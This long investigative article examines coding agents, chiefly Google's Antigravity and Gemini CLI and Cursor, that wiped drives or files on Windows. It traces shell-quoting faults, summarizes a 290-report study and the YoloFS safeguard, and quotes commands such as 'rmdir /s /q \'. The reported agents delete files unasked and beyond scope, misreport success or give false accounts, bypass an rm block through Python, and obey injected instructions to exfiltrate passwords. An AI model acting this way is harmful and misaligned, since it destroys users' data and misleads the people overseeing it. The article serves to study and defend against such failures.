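Reddit users immediately criticized Tassos for using Turbo mode, and so did commenters elsewhere. On Hacker News, sunaookami compared him to someone who switches off a safety feature and is then surprised to shoot himself in the foot. sunaookami wrote that Turbo was not the default, that Antigravity clearly stated what the mode did, and that Tassos had not even put `rmdir` on the deny list.

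Those criticisms are largely accurate. An entry for `rmdir` would probably have held the command back. But to add one, a user has to know that `rmdir` exists, that an agent may use it to clear a cache, and that it can empty a drive. Someone who knows a little HTML and JavaScript could easily be unaware of all this.

Tassos accepted part of the blame. "Trusting the AI blindly was my mistake," he wrote in the description of his video, as Landymore reported. He warned others against using Turbo mode, at least when starting out, and said he did not expect to use Antigravity again. On Reddit, however, he argued that when a tool can issue a catastrophic and irreversible command, "the responsibility is shared" between the user who trusted it and the company that built it with "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". He also told his critics that if there was any chance of such a mistake,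 "the only option should be OFF", according to PiunikaWeb.

He also argued in his defense that Google had offered the product to people like him. The company advertised Antigravity as "built for user trust" and listed "a hobbyist vibe-coding in their spare time" among its intended users. VentureBeat quoted a broader ambition, to "enable anyone with an idea to experience liftoff". TechRadar described Turbo as a mode for power users who are confident in the AI, but hobbyists and professionals installed the same program and saw the same options.

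Coding Blocks likened "Agent-driven development", the option on the set-up screen with the fewest interruptions, to hiring a highly trusted assistant and recommended it for fast prototyping as well as for experienced users. Tassos, a photographer making a first version of a small app, could reasonably have thought he was prototyping. There is no record of whether he chose Turbo on that screen or switched it on later.

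A reader of Slashdot's *Google's Vibe Coding Platform Deletes Entire Drive* compared Antigravity with OpenAI's Codex, where the equivalent option is called `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. The reader thought that users who typed those words had only themselves to blame, but that if Antigravity's warning was less clear, the tool deserved blame too. Another reader doubted that a frightening name would help, since most people don't know what an approval or a sandbox is and would press Enter to see what happened. Both have a point, but the name "Turbo" suggests only speed and doesn't warn users of the risk.

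How-To Geek reported that Tassos also objected that Antigravity had never asked him for access to the whole drive, which is his best argument. A user had to change a setting before the agent's file tools could reach beyond the workspace, and Google advised caution with that setting because it "could expose local secret or sensitive data to the Agent". The warning covers reading but not deletion, and it omits the fact that a terminal command could already reach the rest of the drive with the setting off. A careful user who read it could have concluded that his photographs were out of the agent's reach.

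Several critics told him that he should have run the agent in a container or a virtual machine, which would have kept it away from the rest of the computer. He replied, according to Windows Central, that nothing in the set-up process had suggested doing so. The Hacker News commenter lifthrasiir pointed out that Windows, which he was using, lacks a simple, lightweight sandbox, and that using Docker as one is cumbersome even for developers who work on Windows. Another commenter, nomilk, admitted to having always assumed that the real protection against an agent wiping a disk was that it was statistically improbable.

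A Slashdot reader called fuzzyfuzzyfungus blamed Google. The reader argued that the bad command would have done no damage outside the project folder if Antigravity had confined the agent's shell commands to it, and that a company that has built a browser and an operating system employs people who know how to do this. Another reader wanted any operation on a root folder to require two confirmations from the user. Either measure would have worked even if Tassos didn't know what `rmdir` was, as long as it applied to the command the shell actually ran.

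It is less clear whether a more cautious setting would have saved Tassos's files. How-To Geek cited a commenter who could reproduce the problem only in Turbo mode, but gave no details of the test. Under Auto, the terminal setting in the preset that Google recommended, the agent would have decided whether to ask for approval, and it would have had little reason to ask before a command meant to clear a cache. Under Off, Tassos would have seen the command before it ran. If it ended in `d:\`, he might well have stopped it, even without knowing what the switches did. If the model had written the correct path and another program had then cut it short, he would have seen an ordinary request to delete a cache folder and probably approved it.

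## Cursor, 2026: quoting errors that turn a folder path into a whole drive

Cursor is another company's code editor with its own coding agent. Starting in June 2026, at least four Windows users reported on its forum that the agent had emptied a drive while trying to delete one folder. Two of them published the exact command and some of the shell's output, evidence that is missing from the Antigravity case. The fault they exposed may also explain how Gupta's files ended up in the top folder of his C: drive.

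### Four reports from Cursor users

On 15 June a user asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to the D: drive. The move worked. The agent then decided, without being asked, to remove the empty folder left behind. *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* (2026) gives the command as Cursor stored it. Here it is with the user's name left out and the folder's Chinese name replaced by "project":

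```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"c:\Users\...\Desktop\project\"" 2>&1; python -c "..."
```

The Python code at the end checked only whether the desktop folder, which the agent had meant to delete, still existed. The command had printed about 95 kilobytes of "access denied" messages about files in places such as Program Files, whereas deleting one empty folder would have printed nothing. The user lost many installed programs and had to reinstall Windows.

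The user put the loss at about 200 GB. The post describes this as a fall in free space, but deleting files would have increased free space, so the figures probably refer to space in use. The user had also asked a language model, GLM-5.2, to search the saved Cursor data, as Gupta had asked models to analyze his session. Unlike Gupta, this user published the stored command and part of its output, so readers can check the analysis against them.

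A Cursor staff member replied that the report matched "behavior we already know about on Windows". The staff member would not give a date for a fix, but recommended a setting that makes the agent ask before every command. Cursor also had a protection against deletions, but the staff member said it mainly caught `rm`, the Unix command.

The second well-documented case followed on 28 July. According to Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *Agent Shell*, a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, had finished converting a spreadsheet and wanted to delete its temporary folder. It ran this:

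```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

The command ran for 41 seconds, during which Windows' log of changes to the drive recorded about 210,000 deletions. The error messages named `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`, both outside the temporary folder. Most of the D: drive was deleted, except for files that running programs had open. The agent received an exit code of 32 and a note that the temporary folder still existed, and concluded that the cleanup had failed.

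Cursor's staff told Aleksey_Nm that he had not misconfigured anything and that the quoting "can collapse so the delete resolves to the drive root". They advised him to approve deletions manually, since Cursor had no sandbox for terminal commands on Windows.

The other two reports contain less evidence. Cuckoo_guo (2026) wrote in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* that the agent had tried to delete one add-on for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, but started deleting from the root of the D: drive instead. The deleted files included the ComfyUI installation and some games. Staff blamed quoting between PowerShell and cmd.exe and asked for the exact command, which does not appear in the thread.

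In *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, a user asked the agent to delete a desktop app it had built and the files it had downloaded. Windows blocked the deletion because the app was still running. The agent tried again with `rmdir /s /q`, passed from PowerShell to cmd.exe, and deleted about 80 GB. The user said the command had run automatically. Staff said this was a bug they were already tracking and that it was unrelated to the user's setup.

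Another forum member, Warren_Young, suggested in that thread that Cursor limits the agent to the folder it is opened in, and staff repeated this as helpful advice. The suggestion does not fit the other reports. Aleksey_Nm had opened `D:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check`, and the deletion still covered the whole drive.

All four accounts come from the people who lost the files, and no outside examiner is known to have checked them. But Cursor's staff recognized the fault in every thread, and the company would have little reason to accept blame for a bug that didn't exist.

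### How a path becomes a single backslash

The command `cmd /c` starts cmd.exe, which runs the text that follows as a command and then exits. Here the text contained spaces, so the agent put quotation marks around it. The folder path inside the text was also in quotation marks, so the command needed a way to distinguish the inner marks from the outer ones.

Many programming languages use a backslash to include a quotation mark in quoted text. In these languages, `\"` is part of the text, which ends at the next quotation mark without a backslash. PowerShell uses a backtick instead. cmd.exe doesn't follow the backslash rule either, and can treat the backslash as part of a path. On Windows, a path that begins with a backslash starts at the root of the current drive.

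None of the four threads works through what happens next, but PowerShell's rules make it possible to reconstruct. Suppose the agent wants to delete `D:\Work\cache` and writes:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"D:\Work\cache\""
```

PowerShell takes the first inner quotation mark as the end of the quoted text. That leaves `rmdir /s /q \` as one piece and the folder path as another. It passes both to cmd.exe, which removes the remaining marks and runs:

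```
rmdir /s /q \ D:\Work\cache\
```

The command now lists two folders to delete, separated by a space. The first is a single backslash, which means the root of the drive, and the second is the intended target.

The published evidence fits this well. The error messages list the files as `\PROGRA~1\...` and `\System Volume Information`, with no drive letter. If `rmdir` had received `C:\` or `D:\`, the paths should have started with that letter. The command from 15 June also has a semicolon before its Python check. PowerShell uses semicolons to separate commands and cmd.exe does not, so cmd.exe cannot have been the first program to read that line.

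The fault is slightly worse than the users described. A single backslash doesn't specify a drive, so the command empties whichever drive the working directory is on. If the example above were run from a folder on E:, it would start deleting E:, even though the only path in it is on D:.

The user who lost the C: drive thought that cmd.exe had stripped the outer quotation marks and damaged the path inside. It does strip them, but that alone would leave a backslash directly in front of `c:\Users`, which is not a valid path and should produce an error. A small software project had this problem in February 2026, when its program showed users an error message instead of opening a terminal in the folder they had chosen. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot (2026), in *Fix "filename, directory name, or volume label syntax is incorrect"*, traced the error to a path whose quotation marks had become `\"`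 on the way to cmd.exe. That account does not involve PowerShell, and no files were deleted.

Aleksey_Nm blamed a trailing backslash, but the path in his command did not end in one. A path written as `"D:\folder\"` can confuse programs that read the last two characters as part of the text. In his command, the backslash before the closing quotation mark only marked it as an inner quotation mark. Misreading that quotation mark would also have damaged the end of the path, whereas the deletion went wrong at the beginning.

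He also suspected the working directory, which was inside the folder being deleted. That probably explains why the temporary folder survived, because Windows won't remove a folder that a running program is using as its working directory. It doesn't explain why files outside the folder were deleted, since `rmdir` deletes only the folder it is given and that folder's contents. Staff told Aleksey_Nm that he was right about the cause, but they repeated only the part about quoting.

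Nobody in the threads posted the result of a controlled test. An easy, harmless test would be to run the line in PowerShell with `echo`, which only prints what follows it, in place of `rmdir /s /q`. If the reconstruction is right, the output should be a single backslash, a space and the path.

This quoting problem is much older than coding agents. In October 2024, qmuntal, a contributor to the Go programming language, was trying to make Go pass commands to `cmd /c` safely. He or she found that some existing programs relied on the text not being properly escaped, so fixing the escaping for everyone would have broken those programs.

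In both recorded Cursor commands, the inner quotation marks were already wrong when the agent submitted them. The model seems to have followed the quoting rules of a different language, a mistake a programmer new to Windows could also make, and the harness ran the commands unchanged.

### Gemini CLI: a path that leads to the C: drive

In Gupta's session, by contrast, the model wrote `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which is correct for cmd.exe, without `cmd /c`. According to Google's documentation from early July 2025, the harness added `cmd /c` to every Windows command.

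An early copy of Gemini CLI's source code, undated but with the same three arguments for the shell tool as the July documentation, shows how the program started cmd.exe. It ran on Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and used a Node.js function called `spawn`, to which it passed `/c` and the model's command separately. Windows takes a single line of text, so Node.js had to join the two, and as Copilot noted in the other project, it writes inner quotation marks as `\"`. The Gemini CLI code did not set `windowsVerbatimArguments`, an option that turns off this escaping, as a user explains in *Antigravity IDE WSL Project Crash*, a bug report about a different fault.

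If Gupta had this version, his command should have changed as follows:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| The model's command | `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` |
| The line Node.js builds | `cmd.exe /c "mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\""` |
| After cmd.exe removes the outer marks | `mkdir \"..\anuraag_xyz project\"` |
| The path without its quotation marks | `\..\anuraag_xyz project\` |
| The folder it refers to | `C:\anuraag_xyz project` |

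The added backslash makes the path start at the root of the drive instead of the test folder. The two dots then have no effect, because nothing lies above the root. This path had no drive letter, so it stayed valid but pointed to a different location. With a drive letter, it would have become invalid and caused an error, as happened in the project that Copilot repaired.

The same change would have affected `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, so the files, like the folder, would have ended up in `C:\`. This explains why `mkdir` reported no error, which had puzzled readers. The command had worked, as Ukv had guessed. It also explains another puzzle, why the files turned up in `C:\` instead of on the desktop, if the comment quoting Gupta is accurate.

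Another commenter in the Hacker News thread on frontpage, furyofantares, advised against spaces in folder names but thought they had played no part here. If the quoting explanation is right, the space was essential, because without it the path would not have needed quotation marks and Node.js would have had nothing to change.

This is still a hypothesis, as neither Google nor Gupta is known to have confirmed it, and the undated code may not match the version he installed. It also doesn't easily explain why the attempts to move the files back failed, since the same alteration should have sent those commands to the folder in `C:\`, where the files were. They might have failed anyway if the agent used `"..\anuraag_xyz project\*"` to select everything in the folder, because the closing quotation mark would have added a backslash after the asterisk and produced a path that matches no files.

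The session log attached to issue 4586, which the AI Incident Database links to, can be used to test this hypothesis. If it is right, commands that quote the name of the item being moved would fail, because Windows would look for that item in the root of the drive, while commands that leave the name unquoted would work. A log entry showing a quoted subfolder moving successfully out of the test folder would be evidence against the hypothesis.

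A later version of the Gemini CLI documentation, which also covers interactive commands, still specifies `cmd.exe /c`, but Google's current version uses `powershell.exe -NoProfile -Command`. Commands therefore no longer go through cmd.exe by default, which removes this particular way of reaching the root. The change doesn't show that Google had found the fault, since there are other reasons to prefer PowerShell. A risk also remains, because a model that writes its own `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"...\""` would send it through PowerShell and then cmd.exe, as in Cursor.

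### Antigravity: what the missing log would have to show

The evidence for a quoting error is weaker for Tassos's D: drive because the exact command is missing, although the result looks the same as in the Cursor reports. The reported switches suggest cmd.exe, but in *Windows terminal commands hang on "Running..."*, a user's report of a different problem, Antigravity ran its commands in PowerShell. If Tassos's copy also used PowerShell, both shells were involved, as in Cursor.

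Antigravity's own software has mishandled commands on Windows in other ways. In that report, the program treated `c:\` and `C:\` as different places and got stuck waiting for a folder change that had already happened. In *Antigravity IDE WSL Project Crash*, it used the wrong kind of quotation marks, so Windows cut an installation script off at the first space. *Windows: Terminal commands fail due to macOS sandbox-exec* reports that an update made Antigravity put a macOS program's name in front of every command, which caused them all to fail. None of these faults deleted anything, and the last appeared well after November 2025, but they make the agent's claim that its command was "critically mishandled by the system" more plausible.

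To support the hypothesis, the missing log would have to show that the command named the cache folder, probably with `\"` around the path, and that PowerShell read it before cmd.exe. The working directory would have to be on the D: drive. Any errors for files Windows refused to delete should list paths that start with a backslash, not a drive letter. If the model wrote `rmdir /s /q d:\`, the hypothesis is wrong, and those paths should start with `d:\`.

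How-To Geek printed the command in that form, which would be evidence against a quoting fault if the text came from a log. But the Cursor user who lost the C: drive also summarized the command as `rmdir /s /q C:\`, although the stored version named a folder on the desktop. People describing such an accident naturally write down what the command did rather than its exact text. A quoting fault is therefore only a reasonable guess for Antigravity, but it is the best available explanation for Gemini CLI.

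### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

Gupta's title blamed a hallucination, the usual term for a confident statement by a language model that has no basis in fact. Most people who covered the incident also assumed that the agent had made up the folder. If Node.js altered the path, the folder did exist, and the model's command was reasonable as written, as was its conclusion that the command had worked. The model would have been wrong about where the folder was because the harness had changed the location without recording the change.

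The word fits better at the end of the session, when the agent said the data was permanently lost. The first error would be an ordinary software bug, and a more capable model writing the same correct command would have triggered it too.

Listing the destination folder might not have exposed it either. If the agent had run `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, the harness would have altered that path in the same way, and all the files would have appeared to be in place. The only clue would have been the full folder path that `dir` prints above the listing.

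Gupta had even less chance of noticing the change, because in the early source code the approval prompt displays the model's command before Node.js alters it. He would have approved a slightly different command from the one cmd.exe ran. The result sent back to the model also repeats the original command, and it gives the working directory only as "(root)", meaning the project root.

A commenter in Cuckoo_guo's thread argued that reviewing a command before approving it works only if the user can interpret it exactly as cmd.exe does, "which nobody does mid-task". A Cursor staff member agreed that the command looks fine until the path resolves to the drive root, but still recommended turning on approval prompts.

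## Other reports of lost files from users of Google's agents

Other users besides Gupta and Tassos reported losing files to Google's agents, at least one of them before Gupta. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) lists a worse case from Gemini CLI's issue tracker on GitHub. The agent used `rm -rf` to delete the contents of a user's home folder, including documents, downloads and the desktop. The user had clicked "allow always" during the installation of a software package. GitHub numbers a project's issues in the order they arrive, so this report, issue 2617, came well before Gupta's, issue 4586.

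### Reports about Gemini CLI

In early August 2025, a user warned on Google's developer forum, in Vietnamese and English, that Gemini CLI had deleted files across a Windows system when it ran in the root directory. This is one person's account, but the risk follows from how the program works. Gemini CLI treats the folder where it starts as the project root and limits its file tools to that folder. If someone starts it in `C:\`, that limit covers the whole drive, and so does a command to delete everything in the current folder.

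By March 2026 the tracker also included issue 19729, in which the agent deleted a folder called `.git.bak` while cleaning up. Git keeps a project's history in a hidden folder called `.git`, and `.bak` is a common ending for backup copies. Deleting the folder destroyed the local commit history, which according to Zhong and colleagues could be recovered only from a snapshot, an earlier state of the disk that the ZFS file system had kept. The command probably did what the agent intended, but the agent was wrong to assume that a folder with that name was clutter. Listing the disk's contents afterwards would only have confirmed that the folder was gone.

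Files can also lose most of their contents without any deletion command. In issue 18764, the agent read part of a large file and then used its `write_file` tool to overwrite the whole file with that part. For example, an agent that had read only the first 2,000 lines of a 5,000-line file would erase the other 3,000. The agent in the issue then made the loss worse by trying to repair the damage with `git checkout`, which can replace a file with the last version the user committed.

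This kind of loss is much more common than an emptied drive among the study's 32 reports about Gemini. Eight describe edits that cut or overwrote existing content, and seven of those involve the tool that writes a whole file. Another user lost 11.5 hours of uncommitted work when the agent ran `git clean` and `git reset --hard`. The study's one-line summaries do not give the model version, though Gemini CLI uses Google's own models. They are based on users' accounts, and Zhong and colleagues do not report reproducing any of the faults.

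### Reports about Antigravity

*CRITICAL BUG*, a forum post about a Windows 11 laptop on 21 July 2026, describes the case most like Tassos's. The agent had been downloading academic journals for hours when a minor download error occurred. The user told it to stop, delete the working folders it had created in that session, and start again. The agent then deleted personal files and parts of Windows from the C: drive.

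In its apology, the agent gave the command as `rmdir /s /q \` and attributed the deletion to Windows reading "a special character" as an order to delete the root. The Cursor commands would also have left a single backslash in front of the intended path, so this is the strongest evidence so far that Antigravity had the same quoting fault. It is not conclusive, because the command comes from the apology rather than a log, and the model may have written the lone backslash itself. The incident also happened eight months after Tassos's, probably in a different version of the program.

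The user's own account changed too. In the original post, the user claimed to have lost "decades of unrecoverable personal files" and said that the agent had not asked for confirmation. The user later wrote that most of the files had come back from the cloud, and that approving the agent's requests had become natural after a long run without problems. The user may therefore have approved the destructive command.

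In the undated post *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes another admission, in which the agent said it had tried to remove a conflicting folder called `[id]` but had deleted the entire web project instead. It gave the command as `cmd /c "rd /s /q"` and said it had been running for more than 16 minutes. Part of the command must be missing, because `rd` with no folder name only prints an error.

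The quarter-hour running time is also odd for deleting a week-old web project, since one of the Cursor commands deleted most of a drive in under a minute. Either the command had hung, as other Antigravity commands did on Windows, or it was deleting more than the project, though Saw_Moe mentioned no other losses.

A reader of *CRITICAL BUG* thought that Antigravity's models were "AWFUL at working with PowerShell" and preferred to have them write Python scripts on Windows. That avoids some quoting problems, but Python has traps of its own. _Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes an agent that was revising firmware, the software built into a device. It wanted to make the same change in many files and ran code equivalent to this:

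```
open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))
```

Python works through the line from left to right, so it opens the file for writing, which empties it, before reading it. It then transforms an empty text and writes back the result. About 54 files lost their contents, and many ended up holding a single newline character. The agent had reported a successful build, but the build had run before this command. Antigravity's Undo button did nothing, and _Z11 lost the uncommitted work when restoring the project from Git.

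This is the most convincing of the Antigravity reports because anyone who knows Python can check that such a line would empty the files. Someone who replied could not reproduce the problem, possibly because the agent did not write the same line again.

Other reports contain much less that can be checked. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, David_Alves describes losing the C: drive of a laptop and then, about two months later, a project on a new computer. The second time, the user had asked the agent to close any program that was using a workspace folder, so that the user could delete the folder by hand. The agent apparently also deleted the project, including its Git folders. The report includes no command or log. Another reader who had suffered a similar loss said it never happened again after they turned off the agent's access to files outside the workspace. That setting does not cover shell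 commands, so it may not be why the losses stopped.

*Critical Bug Report* complained that Antigravity removed working code, and later that it wiped entire projects with both the "Fast" and the "Pro" model. One update includes what looks like a chatbot's advice on posting it: "Once you drop that into the thread, it will flag the engineers". The loss may be real, but if a chatbot helped write the report, it is hard to tell which details the user observed.

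| Loss | Date | Model | Command | Where the command comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and parts of Windows on a C: drive, mostly restored from the cloud | 21 July 2026 | Not named | `rmdir /s /q \` | The agent's apology |
| A week's work on a web project | Undated | Claude, according to the title | `cmd /c "rd /s /q"`, without its path | The agent's admission |
| About 54 source files, restored except for uncommitted work | Undated | Not named | A Python rewrite | The user's paraphrase |
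| A C: drive, then a project on another computer | Undated | Not named | Not given | No source |

### Google's product or Google's model

In the title, Saw_Moe blames Anthropic's Claude for something that happened in Google's program, which is plausible because Antigravity also runs Claude models. *[DATA LOSS] Session history permanently destroyed after unclean shutdown* lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the model in use. But in that report, a list of more than 100 past conversations vanished after the computer restarted abruptly. The user traced the loss to a damaged index in Antigravity, and the model was not involved.

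A Google model can also delete files when it runs inside another company's tool. *Cursor tried to wipe my computer* describes a Mac user who was running Gemini 2.5 Pro inside Cursor with automatic execution turned on. While cleaning up, Gemini wrote the command `rm -rf /crushwork ~/`, and Cursor ran it without asking. The first path was presumably the intended target, but the second, `~/`, stands for the user's home folder. The command deleted the desktop and the keychain, where macOS stores passwords.

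A tally of "Google incidents" would therefore depend on whether it counted Google's models or its programs. It might also include cases where no agent chose to delete anything. In *Bug Report*, a user of Google AI Studio, a browser-based development tool, blames a fault in the file-synchronization code, which changing the model would not fix. The user says that when the browser was busy, the program failed to read some files in time, treated them as empty or deleted, and copied the deletion to the server.

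Users of OpenAI's Codex have also reported lost files. In one report in the study by Zhong and colleagues, the Codex app for Windows deleted more than 370 GB outside the project folder, and at least eight other users described similar losses. Another report attributes the deletion of a Codex user's workspace to an `rmdir` command that went wrong as it passed through several shells.

### A study of 290 reports

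For a paper at SOSP 2026, a conference on operating systems, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code had the most reports, with 97, followed by Codex with 61 and Cursor with 37.

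The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (where someone had demonstrated an attack), and 83 as weaknesses without a demonstrated effect. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define their labels, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% were overwrites or other writes, 39% were deletions, and 17% were leaks of secrets such as passwords. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of them. Among reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognized the harm and apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. The long apology in Tassos's case was therefore unusual. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly unrecoverable.

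The study then sorted causes into faults of the model, the harness and the user. A report could have several, so the counts overlap.

| Cause | Reports out of 290 | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Model took the wrong action | 130 | Tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the home folder |
| Model did not follow instructions | 56 | Deleted three days of work despite a written rule |
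| Model obeyed hidden instructions from an attacker | 21 | Read passwords and sent them to an outside website |
| Harness protections failed | 147 | Blocked `rm`, but the agent deleted files through Python |
| Harness rules were too rigid | 130 | User turned off deletion protection to get a task done, then lost 90% of a project |
| User had approved actions in advance | 80 | User turned on "YOLO mode" to avoid constant prompts |
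| Approval prompt was uninformative | 31 | Prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, a script that contained malicious code |

In all, the harness contributed to 218 reports, the model to 168 and the user to 105. These figures depend on how the researchers assigned causes. They classified malformed quoting as "incorrect tool use", a type of wrong action by the model that accounted for 27 reports. That fits the Cursor cases, but in Gupta's session the harness may have damaged a correct command.

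The study's list also shows how hard it is to classify reports from a distance. Two entries appear to describe Tassos's drive, one citing a security blog and the other Reddit, although the researchers meant to exclude duplicates. The Reddit entry gives the cause as a "quote-handling path resolution bug", which would support the quoting explanation, but it cites no evidence beyond the thread. According to the paper's text, an agent removed a set of developer tools from a Mac, but according to the list, Gemini CLI only attempted to. The list does not include Gupta's issue 4586.

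### A file system that holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues concluded from these reports that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to the disk. They proposed moving the protection into the file system, the part of an operating system that carries out every read, write and deletion. A filter that looks for `rm` can miss the same deletion written in Python, but both commands go through the file system.

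Their version, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS leaves the original on the disk but hides it from the agent. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS puts the changed copy in a separate store. The agent can keep working as though the changes were real.

After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. The agent cannot commit its own changes to the disk. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits or discards them.

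Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS has to control some actions before they happen. It gives each file or folder a rule, such as allow, ask or deny, which applies to any command that tries to open it. If the rule is "ask", the command waits while the user sees the exact path and decides. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

This design suits both famous incidents, although YoloFS runs only on Linux and both men were using Windows. Tassos would have seen a list of deletions covering his whole drive before any of them took effect. Gupta would have seen that his files were moving to `C:\`, which neither he nor the agent knew.

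The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a "formatter" that also deleted documentation. They ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and three other agents without it. They also gave each of the five setups 112 simple file operations to see whether the extra protection interfered with them.

| Setup | 11 tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | Average requests to the user per routine task |
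|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent reversed the damage in 8; YoloFS held it for review in 3 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

The eight reversals are impressive because nobody had told the agent to look for damage. For example, it saw that a code-checking tool had deleted two files, found this unusual, and went back to the snapshot. It did not reverse the damage in the other three tasks. In one of them, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but accepted it as a normal part of deployment.

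In those three tasks, YoloFS would have saved the files only if a person had read the final list of changes and objected. The test used an automated program in place of a person, so it didn't measure how often people would do this. Someone who has stopped reading approval prompts may also skim a list of several thousand changes. Codex asked no more questions than YoloFS on routine tasks, so the stronger argument for YoloFS is that it makes changes reversible.

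Gemini CLI scored low on the routine tasks mostly because it did not let file tools work outside the project folder. With YoloFS, reading and writing a large file took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system, and committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds.

### Why the reports do not give a failure rate

The two famous cases were not isolated, but these reports don't establish how often Google's agents destroy files. Calculating a rate requires the number of sessions as well as the number of losses, and none of these sources gives the number of sessions.

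The study collected 97 reports about Claude Code and 32 about Gemini, but Claude Code may have had more users, or users who were more inclined to file bug reports, so the difference does not mean that it is three times as dangerous. Most of the sample came from GitHub, which favors programs with a busy public issue tracker there. One of the 32 reports about Gemini describes no loss and is instead a request for a warning when the program automatically approves commands like `rm`.

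Users also choose what to report, and few post that an agent cleared a cache correctly. Some losses go unreported because nobody notices them, which is more likely with a shortened log file than with an empty drive. Forum threads about a loss attract others who have had one, as David_Alves's did, so several reports in one place may reflect people finding the thread through a search engine more than a sudden rise in failures. People who are angry or want compensation, as the user who wrote *CRITICAL BUG* did, also have a reason to describe the damage at its worst.

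Incident catalogues don't count these cases consistently. The AI Incident Database lists one incident for Gemini CLI, while the study has 32 reports about Gemini. The OECD combines Gupta's missing files and an unrelated security flaw in one entry, but Zhong and colleagues seem to have made two entries for Tassos's drive.

Some reports also repeat earlier incidents as if they were new. In *Gemini CLI Bug Report*, the folder named after Claude was called "Claude-code-experiments". Apart from the capital letter, LatestLY gave the same name for the folder in Gupta's session. When another forum member suggested sharing the screenshots and logs, the poster admitted owning only the machine on which Gemini had denied hating Claude, not the one where the incident had happened. Counting the post as a separate case would probably mean counting Gupta's twice, and counting it as a deletion, although he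 reportedly found his files.

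## How Google responded

Google said little in public about either incident. Over the following year it changed many of the settings that control what its agents can do to a disk, but it is not known to have linked any of those changes to the loss of Gupta's files or the data on Tassos's drive.

### Public statements and forum replies

Mashable asked Google about Gupta's report in July 2025 but had not received a reply by publication, according to the text that Slashdot reproduced. Gupta had also filed issue 4586 with Google's developers and attached a log of the session. It is unclear whether they answered him. The AI Incident Database links to the issue and the log, and suttontom quoted Gupta's correction from the issue, but neither mentioned a reply from Google or whether Google had closed the issue.

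Google did comment on Gemini CLI's safety at about that time, but in response to a different problem, a flaw that the security company Tracebit had found in the program. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* quoted the Google team that handles such reports: "Our security model for the CLI is centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing." The team added that anyone who chose to work without a sandbox saw a warning in red text throughout the session.

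Tracebit pointed out that Gemini CLI ran without a sandbox by default, so a user could see the red warning without having chosen to run it that way. The warning also looked the same whatever the agent was doing, so even if Gupta had it on his screen, he could not have learned from it that a particular command was about to move his files to the wrong place.

Asked about Tassos's drive, a Google spokesperson told The Register in December 2025, "We're aware of this report and we're actively investigating what this developer encountered." The spokesperson said Google took such issues seriously, but did not comment on whether vibe-coding tools had a wider problem.

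Google does not appear to have published any findings. The AI Incident Database created its entry on the case in March 2026, more than three months after the deletion, and recorded only that Google was investigating. By contrast, Cursor's staff publicly acknowledged the fault that had emptied users' drives.

Google's staff replied to reports on the company's forum with standard support language. When Saw_Moe reported losing a week's work, a staff member apologized for "the inconvenience", said that internal teams would investigate, and asked for a bug report through the program's feedback button. No result appears in the thread. Other users recommended Git and explained how to look for older copies of files in the editor's Local History. Reports sent through the feedback button may help Google's engineers, but other users can't see the details or any answer.

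In *CRITICAL BUG*, the user who reported losing a C: drive in July 2026 asked Google to examine the session logs and the data it had collected from the account, and to contact the user directly about compensation. A month later, no reply in the thread was identifiable as Google's. Several other users had replied, mostly to say that someone who gives an agent full access is responsible for what it does.

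Staff could be more specific when the complaint wasn't about lost files. In *[BUG] Windows*, the report of an update that made every command fail, they apologized for the slow answer and recommended a new version. After Erick_Joseph complained about new restrictions in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, a reply apparently from staff gave the version, its release date and the folders affected.

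### The July 2025 patch fixed a different problem

In an AI-generated summary, the OECD combined Gupta's missing files with the flaw Tracebit found and said these harms prompted Google "to issue urgent patches". Google is not known to have patched the problem that lost Gupta's files.

The known Gemini CLI patch was not a response to the file loss, because the flaw it fixed had been reported earlier. That flaw could let an attacker run hidden commands on a user's computer without the user's approval. According to SC Media, Tracebit reported it on 27 June 2025, two days after Gemini CLI came out, and Google fixed it on 25 July in version 0.1.14.

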